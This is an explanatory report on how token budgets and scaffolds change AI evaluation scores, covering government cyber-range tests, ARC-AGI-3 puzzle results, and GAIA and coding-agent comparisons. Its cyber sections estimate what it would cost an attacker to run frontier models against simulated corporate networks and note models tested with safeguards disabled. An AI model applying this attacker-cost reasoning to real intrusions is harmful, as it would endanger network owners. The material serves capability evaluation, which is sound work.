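The Last Ones' minimum of 30 million tokens, spread over the 20 hours an expert would need, comes to roughly 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cover about an hour and 40 minutes. An agent could complete a one-hour task with tokens to spare, but it would run out less than a tenth of the way through a 20-hour task. The evaluator would record a failure whether the model lacked the skill or the tokens. Failures caused by running out of tokens are concentrated among the longest tasks, so they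 lower the fitted time horizon.

In AISI's March tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The overall success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. This pattern helps evaluators extrapolate from runs with smaller budgets, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

The number of tokens needed per hour of task length varies a great deal between tasks and models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise much faster than its fitted exponent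 implies, and are useful only as a very loose guide.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Testing older models with more tokens would not have prepared AISI for the gains from a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. AISI received a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and tested it on two simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this was the first model to finish one of them, The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. It never finished the other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test barely measured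 its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint with the same name, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners. The April evaluation was therefore out of date for a model that companies were already using.

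The change from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence, because no earlier test had shown that ability. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one has to test again or include a safety margin for the difference, however large the first token budget was.

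Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. A real intruder who uses 100 million tokens on trial and error might get caught. AISI has since built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into this network in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time.

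### Who could afford these budgets

A test run with a limit of 50 million tokens doesn't cost much. AISI paid about $10 on average for a capture-the-flag run at that limit, and never as much as $60. A full run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Much of the text in a run is input the model rereads at each step, and developers charge less for it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with 90% off for text it has recently read. If 97 million of the 100 million tokens qualified for the discount, two million were full-price input and one million were output, a run would cost about $170.

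A private individual can afford a few such runs, and an attacker with one target has to pay only for runs against that target. Evaluators have to pay for many more, because they need many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 a run, running 71 tasks five times each costs about $3,600 per model, and testing a second scaffold or a larger token budget would add to that.

Repeated attempts cost more, but an organised group could still afford them. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. If its runs used the same mix of tokens, a full run would cost about $425. At 6 successes in 10 runs, each completed attack on The Last Ones would cost about $700, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time in most countries. A hundred runs would cost around $42,500, which is beyond most hobbyists but within reach of a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group.

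Access is a bigger obstacle than money for the strongest models. An attacker needs an account that the developer hasn't blocked, or a way around the safeguards. The attacker also needs a foothold in the target network, which AISI's simulations supplied at the start. Open-weight models remove the developer's control, but in July the best ones AISI tested were four to seven months behind the frontier. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5. The same run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

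Extra tokens can partly make up for using a weaker model. The Decoder reports that XBOW, a security company, tested how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws and concluded that an agent based on GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when given more time. Restricting the strongest model therefore offers less protection if the next strongest is widely available and attackers are willing to run it for longer.

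AISI and the security company Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish, falls as runs start to succeed, and rises again once extra tokens mostly go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical for someone who wants many successes, but it can be less than a determined attacker would pay for a single one.

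AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. An attacker's best use of 50 million tokens depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short runs use the same number of tokens as one long run and succeed at least once 72% of the time. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, only a longer run could solve more of them. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by reporting results for each task.

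As tokens get cheaper, an evaluator who bases the token limit on what attackers can afford today would have to keep raising it, or test beyond it from the start.

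## ARC-AGI-3: one model, very different scores

A better scaffold can raise a score while using fewer tokens. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 98.6% with another on the same hidden games, and the higher-scoring run cost a third less.

### Games without instructions

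Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. In LS20, for example, players must work out that they are carrying a symbol, that certain markers rotate or recolour it, and that it has to match a target before their energy runs out. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

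The score depends on how many actions a player uses as well as on finishing. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline *h* for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model that completes level *l* in *a* actions earns

$$S_l=\min\left(\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

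and an unfinished level earns zero. Level *l* has weight *l*, so the score for a game with *n* levels is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

with a cap at the share of the total weight that the model completed. The final score is the average over all games.

The squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. In a six-level game, the first level has 1/21 of the weight, so a model that finished only that level, using three times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5%. A model that finished every level using twice as many actions as a person would score 25%.

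An average person would not score 100% either. ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize bases its official scores on 55 "semi-private" games, which it sends to AI companies' models under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. It reserves another 55 for a competition.

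### Official scores from March to September

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5%. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the record was still only 1.5% on 30 June. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

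ARC Prize did not use the same prompt for all of these scores. When it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in June, it reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize would not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long conversation. Astra's best score with it was 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which ARC Prize had measured with the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

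By November, *Results* listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table has one column for the benchmark and does not identify the scaffold.

### Comparisons on the same games

Most teams outside ARC Prize can test only on the public games, so their results should be compared with a baseline score on those games. NVIDIA said its AVO system raised Opus 5 from a "30% model baseline" to 100%, but 30% is the official semi-private score. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculated from ARC Prize's published results that Opus 5 had scored 40.7% on the public games. With VISTA, a scaffold built around images, it scored 100% on those games.

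The table lists the two sets separately. Codex is OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, and Schema is a scaffold that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Schema*.

| Model | Games | Official minimal scaffold | Other scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | semi-private | 62.7% | Provider Adapter 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | semi-private | 54.8% | Provider Adapter 99.9% |
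| Claude Opus 5 | public | 40.7% | VISTA 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | public | 13.3% | two changed settings 38.3%; Codex 62.3%; Schema 96.7%; VISTA 99.0% |

"Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings with the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so small differences between scores mean little.

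Mixing the sets can also reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but only Sol's score came from the public games. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Sol on those games, even with the official scaffold.

The public games may also differ in difficulty from the hidden ones. The benchmark's creators designed the public games to be easier for people and AI systems, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private games. Sol and Opus 5 both scored higher on the public games with the official scaffold, which fits better with the public games being easier. However, the models may also have benefited from seeing public games in training.

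### What the better scaffolds changed

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of Sol's trouble to memory. The official scaffold deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action but kept its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the limit fits about 42 boards, while the human baseline averages nearly 700 actions per game.

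OpenAI changed two settings so that it kept Sol's private reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. AISI's scaffold also used this kind of summarising, called compaction. Sol's public score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, because the model no longer had to work out the game again at each turn.

Han and colleagues measured more changes by adding them to Sol's scaffold one at a time:

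| Set-up, with each row adding to the last | Public score |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, boards as text | 13.3% |
| Boards as images | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files of notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.1% |
| Stored images of every past board, which the model can look up | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% |

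How much each change adds to the score depends on the order in which the changes are made. Images added 34 points at the start, but performance was about the same when Han and colleagues used text boards instead of images in the finished scaffold. A text board uses about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so images may have helped at first partly because they let more of the game fit into memory.

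Notes added only about four points, and another team found their value similarly limited. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a complete log of every board and action. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 41.2% on the public games, compared with 24.0% without the log. Deleting the agent's other files before every turn barely changed its score when it had the log, but lowered its score by about four points when it didn't. Notes are useful mainly when the agent has no other record of the past. An agent has to decide what to write down before it knows which details will matter, whereas a full log lets it go back and check.

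A log can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so the agent also needs a way to search it. In tests by Fox and colleagues, the agent scored 23.1% when it could only read files. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python raised it to 38.3%.

Schema has the model write the rules of a game as a program that takes the current board and an action and predicts the next board. Schema replays every past action through the program and reports each wrong prediction so that the model can correct the rules. The model can then search for a winning sequence inside the program without using real moves. When it plays the sequence, Schema compares each new board with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch. In LS20, for instance, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue, so the model had to add a rule about a marker that changes colours.

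Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the Schema scaffold and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. With the full scaffold, the model scored 72.9%. When it no longer had to stop at the first mismatch between prediction and result, its score fell to 52.4%, the largest drop. In one LS20 level, the model assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. After its first failed prediction, it made another 42 moves, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Replacing the program with a written description of the rules reduced the score to 58.8%.

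However, programs are not essential, since VISTA reached 99–100% without asking the model to write any. The successful scaffolds all let the model consult an accurate record of what happened earlier in the game.

### Does the scaffold reveal ability or supply it?

ARC Prize launched its official leaderboard without custom scaffolds because it wanted to measure the model rather than the human intelligence used to design a system for the benchmark. To show how a scaffold can inflate a score, it released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The software supplies all of the ability, so a perfect public score is weak evidence of a model's ability until someone checks how the scaffold works.

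OpenAI objected that a minimal scaffold isn't neutral. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning over a long conversation, and its products keep it too, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures the model under conditions most customers never encounter. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed. According to The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

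Human testers could remember why they had made their last move, so keeping the model's reasoning gives it something the testers already had. The testers could not run code, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Schema adds still more, because its designers wrote the procedure for testing rules and included ready-made search methods.

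Weaker models scored well below stronger ones with the same scaffold, which suggests that the scaffolds don't supply most of the ability. With VISTA, the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash scored 66.9% and Sol scored 99.0%. With Schema, Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2%.

Models also invented some of the methods themselves. Fox and colleagues did not tell their agent to build a model of each game, but in one maze game it wrote a simulator and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% on all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. Astra, using the standard scaffold and no code, developed a compact notation in its notes for objects, rules and plans. The models could evidently work out unfamiliar rules, and the scaffolds mostly helped them keep track of what they had learned. With fast search and exact arithmetic, however, the computer does work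 that the model would do badly or slowly alone.

### Tuning to the public games

The teams behind VISTA, Schema and PRO-LONG could study all 25 public games while designing their scaffolds. ARC Prize had warned about this at launch. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold from a Duke University team raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

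The example does not fully support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the scaffold worked on TR87 but failed on BP35. That failure may also have been due more to the model than to the scaffold, since Fable 5 later completed every public game with Schema.

Better evidence of a problem comes from ARC Prize's competition, which uses hidden games. ARC Prize reports that one winner of the first milestone prize found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard. That entry used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and its best run had all of the extra machinery switched off.

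Astra's semi-private results are the strongest evidence that tuning does not explain the whole effect. ARC Prize ran both scaffolds itself on games the public had never seen. The Provider Adapter, which uses features already in OpenAI's products, raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort. The custom scaffolds have not had a comparable test. Han and colleagues acknowledge that private games would test VISTA more strongly, although VISTA, Schema and PRO-LONG also improved results on other games or puzzles.

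Many of the models came out after the benchmark, so they might also have been trained on its public games. This could inflate every score in the public rows of the table, but it poorly explains the differences within a row, because the same model had the same training whichever scaffold it used. A scaffold might help a model use a game it has partly memorized, but nobody has shown that this happened.

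Differences in effort settings and action limits also made some comparisons uneven. Opus 5 ran at high effort in the official test and extra-high effort in VISTA. Raising Sol from extra-high to maximum effort added about five points in both Codex and Schema, far less than the 59-point gap for Opus 5. The official test stops a model after five times the human median number of actions on a level. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible, since finishing that late would earn at most about 4% for the level. But a stopped model also can't play the later levels, which have more weight. In the VISTA experiment, higher limits added about four points.

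Selecting the best run for each game can matter more. Fox and colleagues report that an earlier release of Schema kept the better of up to two attempts. In their own tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on single runs and 60.1% when they kept the best of five. Fable 5, with a larger limit on actions, rose only from 94.6% to 97.4% with the best of two, because it had little room to improve.

### What users could get from the same models

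All these objections matter for ranking models. Scores from a common scaffold are easier to compare across companies, and a scaffold designed for one model can make it look better than a rival that doesn't have one. Differences between strong models also shrink as scores approach 100%. Sol and Opus 5 were 27 points apart on the public games with the official scaffold and one point apart with VISTA.

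Someone judging what users can do should start with the products people already have. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official test and 62.3% in Codex, which a customer could use without designing anything. A more determined user could download VISTA or PRO-LONG. Fox and colleagues spent about $1,500 to run Fable 5 once on all 25 games, or $60 per game. Whether the model or the scaffold supplied the missing skill makes no practical difference to this user.

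Gains this large may not carry over to other work. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the model sees that result at once. A program that correctly reproduces the results of hundreds of past moves will often predict the result of the next one. Replaying a log would probably help much less in laboratory work, where the same step can give different results and feedback may take days.

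## Controlled scaffold comparisons, including those that found no gain

On ARC-AGI-3, a better scaffold could multiply a model's score. Researchers have run similar comparisons on questions for general assistants and on programming tasks, changing the scaffold but not the model or the tasks. The measured effects ranged from no detectable effect to 28 percentage points.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

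GAIA is a benchmark for general AI assistants, with questions that may require a model to search the web, read an attached file and do a calculation. A program checks the model's short final answer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the 53 questions at Level 1 and the 86 harder ones at Level 2, with three attempts at each question. Starace published the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

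Each model worked in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and chooses its next action in a simple loop. In planner-actor-rater, it drafts a plan, carries it out with tools, then judges its own answer and may work on it further. In planner-then-executor, it writes a plan without using tools, then follows it in a fresh conversation.

The table gives success rates at Level 2. The figures in brackets leave out attempts that a software fault ended early.

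| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline result is a 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 between ReAct (55.8%) and planner-actor-rater (83.7%). In the main analysis, the gap between these two scaffolds is 14 points.

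### What the 28 points include

The difference between 28 and 14 comes from the fault. When Claude models fetched web pages, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise. This ended 314 attempts, all of them in the two planning scaffolds. Opus made 258 attempts at Level 2 with planner-actor-rater, got 180 right and lost 43 to the fault, so its success rate was either

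$$\frac{180}{258}=69.8\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{180}{258-43}=83.7\%$$

The main analysis counts the lost attempts as failures, which attributes a fault in Anthropic's service to the scaffold. Excluding them assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. This is probably too optimistic, because the fault occurred after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and hard questions are more likely to lead to long conversations. The true gap is therefore probably between the two figures.

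The scaffolds also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but ReAct kept its standard one, which included a browser that the model had to operate page by page. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and tools. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, and many of its calls may have been clicks through pages.

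The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. At Level 2, Opus scored 4 points higher with planner-actor-rater if the lost attempts count as failures and 1 point higher if they don't, and chance could explain either difference. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference either. Haiku scored 20 to 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. How a scaffold organises the work can evidently matter a lot, but the best evidence comes from Haiku and Gemini, which scored higher with opposite designs.

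Starace had also planned to leave the models' reasoning on, but switched it off because its cost varied unpredictably in a pilot. The comparison is still fair because reasoning was off for every model. But a scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace thinking the model would otherwise do unprompted, so the planning scaffolds would probably have added less with reasoning on.

### Which predictions failed

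Starace had predicted that the scaffold would move at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more, and it moved Haiku's by 23. A prediction that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct only at Level 2 was partly correct. The Claude models gained at that level, but Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear gain.

The other two predictions failed. Starace expected planner-then-executor to have its advantage on questions with attached documents. In the main analysis, one of the ten combinations of model and level supported this and four contradicted it. The supporting result disappeared when the lost attempts were excluded. The test was weak, however, because only 16 questions had documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

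Starace also expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. With the lost attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffold at Level 1 fell as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. Starace concluded that the elicitation gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve.

The Level 2 result depends on ReAct, which was the worst scaffold for both Sonnet and Opus. The two scaffolds with equal tools differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace had predicted. Gemini's 11 points still don't fit that pattern, since Gemini is far stronger than Haiku.

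The gap between the best and worst of three scores is also biased upward, because it can never be negative and random variation alone will make it positive. GPT-5.5 had a 6-point gap at Level 2, but no two scaffolds differed significantly for that model.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures time horizons with general-purpose scaffolds, and some readers suspected that this underestimates models whose developers sell polished coding agents. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. He compared their time horizons with those from METR's own scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions at each step, other copies rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the best one.

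With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. To make each sample, a program draws tasks at random from the original results, using some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates both horizons. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, which requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

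The percentages do not measure the share of tasks on which one scaffold beat the other, or the size of any difference. A tiny advantage would produce 100% if it were perfectly consistent, while a large but erratic one might produce 80%.

A moderate improvement could therefore have gone unnoticed. METR did not publish a range for the difference between the scaffolds. In January, it had put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The comparison is more precise than that interval suggests, because both scaffolds faced the same tasks and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. But it may still not be precise enough to detect a horizon that is 50% longer. Jurkovic also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex. He doubted that it would more than double the horizon, but a smaller gain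 could still be substantial.

The test was demanding in that each product had to beat whichever of METR's two scaffolds worked better with its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR had also tried the products with a few earlier models and seen no major improvement.

Products such as Codex and Claude Code may do worse in such tests than in daily use, because their makers expect a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of a four-step plan, judged its solution to be poor, and submitted it anyway. Jurkovic thought that prompts against giving up early might help moderately. Extra tokens did not seem to help, since the preliminary time horizon barely changed when he raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million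 to 32 million.

### Similar pass rates, different token use

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each, with a 15-minute limit per task.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
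| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.15 million | 1.55 million |

For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Even the 8-point difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. Tokens per solved task, including those spent on failures, differed about fortyfold between Goose and OpenCode.

The fortyfold figure is probably much too high. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task. It solved 24 of the 50 tasks, so it averaged 13,500 tokens per task overall, and with an average of 18 turns per task, it apparently used 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally rereads its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn, which would take far more. The same calculation gives about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out most of the text that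 the model reread. Vats and Golev name token accounting as one possible cause of the difference but consider the ratio robust. They counted tokens in the same way for OpenHands and OpenCode, whose token use differed only 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax.

The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. On the eight tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 runs (69%) and the other two in 6 of 16 each (38%). With so few runs, this is only weak evidence that the choice of scaffold can matter more for some kinds of work than the overall average suggests.

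### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Running the same model again in the same scaffold also changes the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software.

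On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

With so few tasks, a comparison can miss a large effect. Two runs disagreed on about six of the 45, and only those six can show which scaffold is better. If the scaffolds were equally good, the chance that all six would favour the same one is

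$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6\approx 0.03$$

So the result would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if all six went the same way, a difference of 13 points. Liu and Han calculated that a test of this size would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

Scaffold comparisons need a rerun even when they use many tasks. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 445 tasks, its scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

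Some differences between scaffolds were too large to dismiss. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The cost difference between scaffolds also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

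*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 642 coding tasks with three open-weight models and three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The scaffold again mattered more in some cases than on average, as one scaffold trailed the other two by 6 to 7.5 points with a model called Inkling.

### Why the results differ

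Much of the disagreement is probably about whether the simpler scaffold already gave the model what it needed. A command line lets a model read files, edit them and run tests, which covers most programming work. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, the number of hard tasks Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can lower scores far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which another scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Starace's ReAct was not broken to that extent, but its browser may have been a poor substitute for web search.

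Developers also train their models heavily on programming, so those models need little help from a scaffold with familiar repairs, whereas ARC-AGI-3's games are designed to be unfamiliar. A scaffold can also supply task knowledge that a weaker model lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points when it built its own task-specific scaffolds, and rose further with scaffolds built by stronger models.

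Memory probably explains part of the contrast too. ARC-AGI-3's standard scaffold left the model with a poor record of the game, whereas in coding tasks the files preserve the work already done, and an agent can reread them or rerun the tests. In Liu and Han's comparison, mini-SWE-agent had no way to shorten a long conversation, and 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B overflowed the context window, but most of these were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds.

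Small samples can make the results look more contradictory than they are. A 50-task study could miss an 8-point gain, and a single run could suggest one that isn't there. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3.

*SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that the effect of the scaffold depended on the model and the scientific field. A finding that a scaffold gives no gain on software repair is therefore weak evidence about its effect on laboratory planning or fraud.

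### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the elicitation gap has probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for using whatever ability it has. This should draw out most of the easily reached ability, at least on tasks like those in training and with similar computing power per attempt. Greenblatt accepts that more ability may remain hidden in messy work whose results are hard to check. For that work, he suggests cautiously assuming that better elicitation could raise the model to the level it already reaches on its training tasks.

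Greenblatt, using GPT-5 as his example, guessed that using far more compute on each task might bring a gain equal to 6 to 12 months of progress, but would be impractically expensive. AISI later got a gain of about that size on hacking tasks by raising token budgets, for around $10 a run, so he seems to have been too pessimistic about the cost.

Critics replied that people will know much more in three years about how to use today's models, just as they now know more about GPT-3 than they did at its release. Failing to think of a new technique today is therefore poor evidence that none exists. They argued that an evaluator who assumes a small gap is claiming to be better at elicitation than every engineer who will later work on the model. Another critic suggested that current methods may gradually stop working as systems become more advanced, and that evaluators might not notice. Others sided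 with Greenblatt, pointing out that METR's scaffold work on GPT-4 had gained far less than OpenAI's own training, and that models often fail because they reason badly about unfamiliar code, which scaffolds can do little to fix.

Data on newer models weakly suggest that the gap between scaffolds is shrinking. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reanalysed coding results from Ramp, a business-software company, which ran 13 models both in their developers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. Models with higher scores on a general index tended to lose less in the generic scaffold. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points and Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4, while Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. The trend just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the index explained only 30% of the variation. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the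 same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The developer may matter as much as the model's strength, since Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both come from Anthropic.

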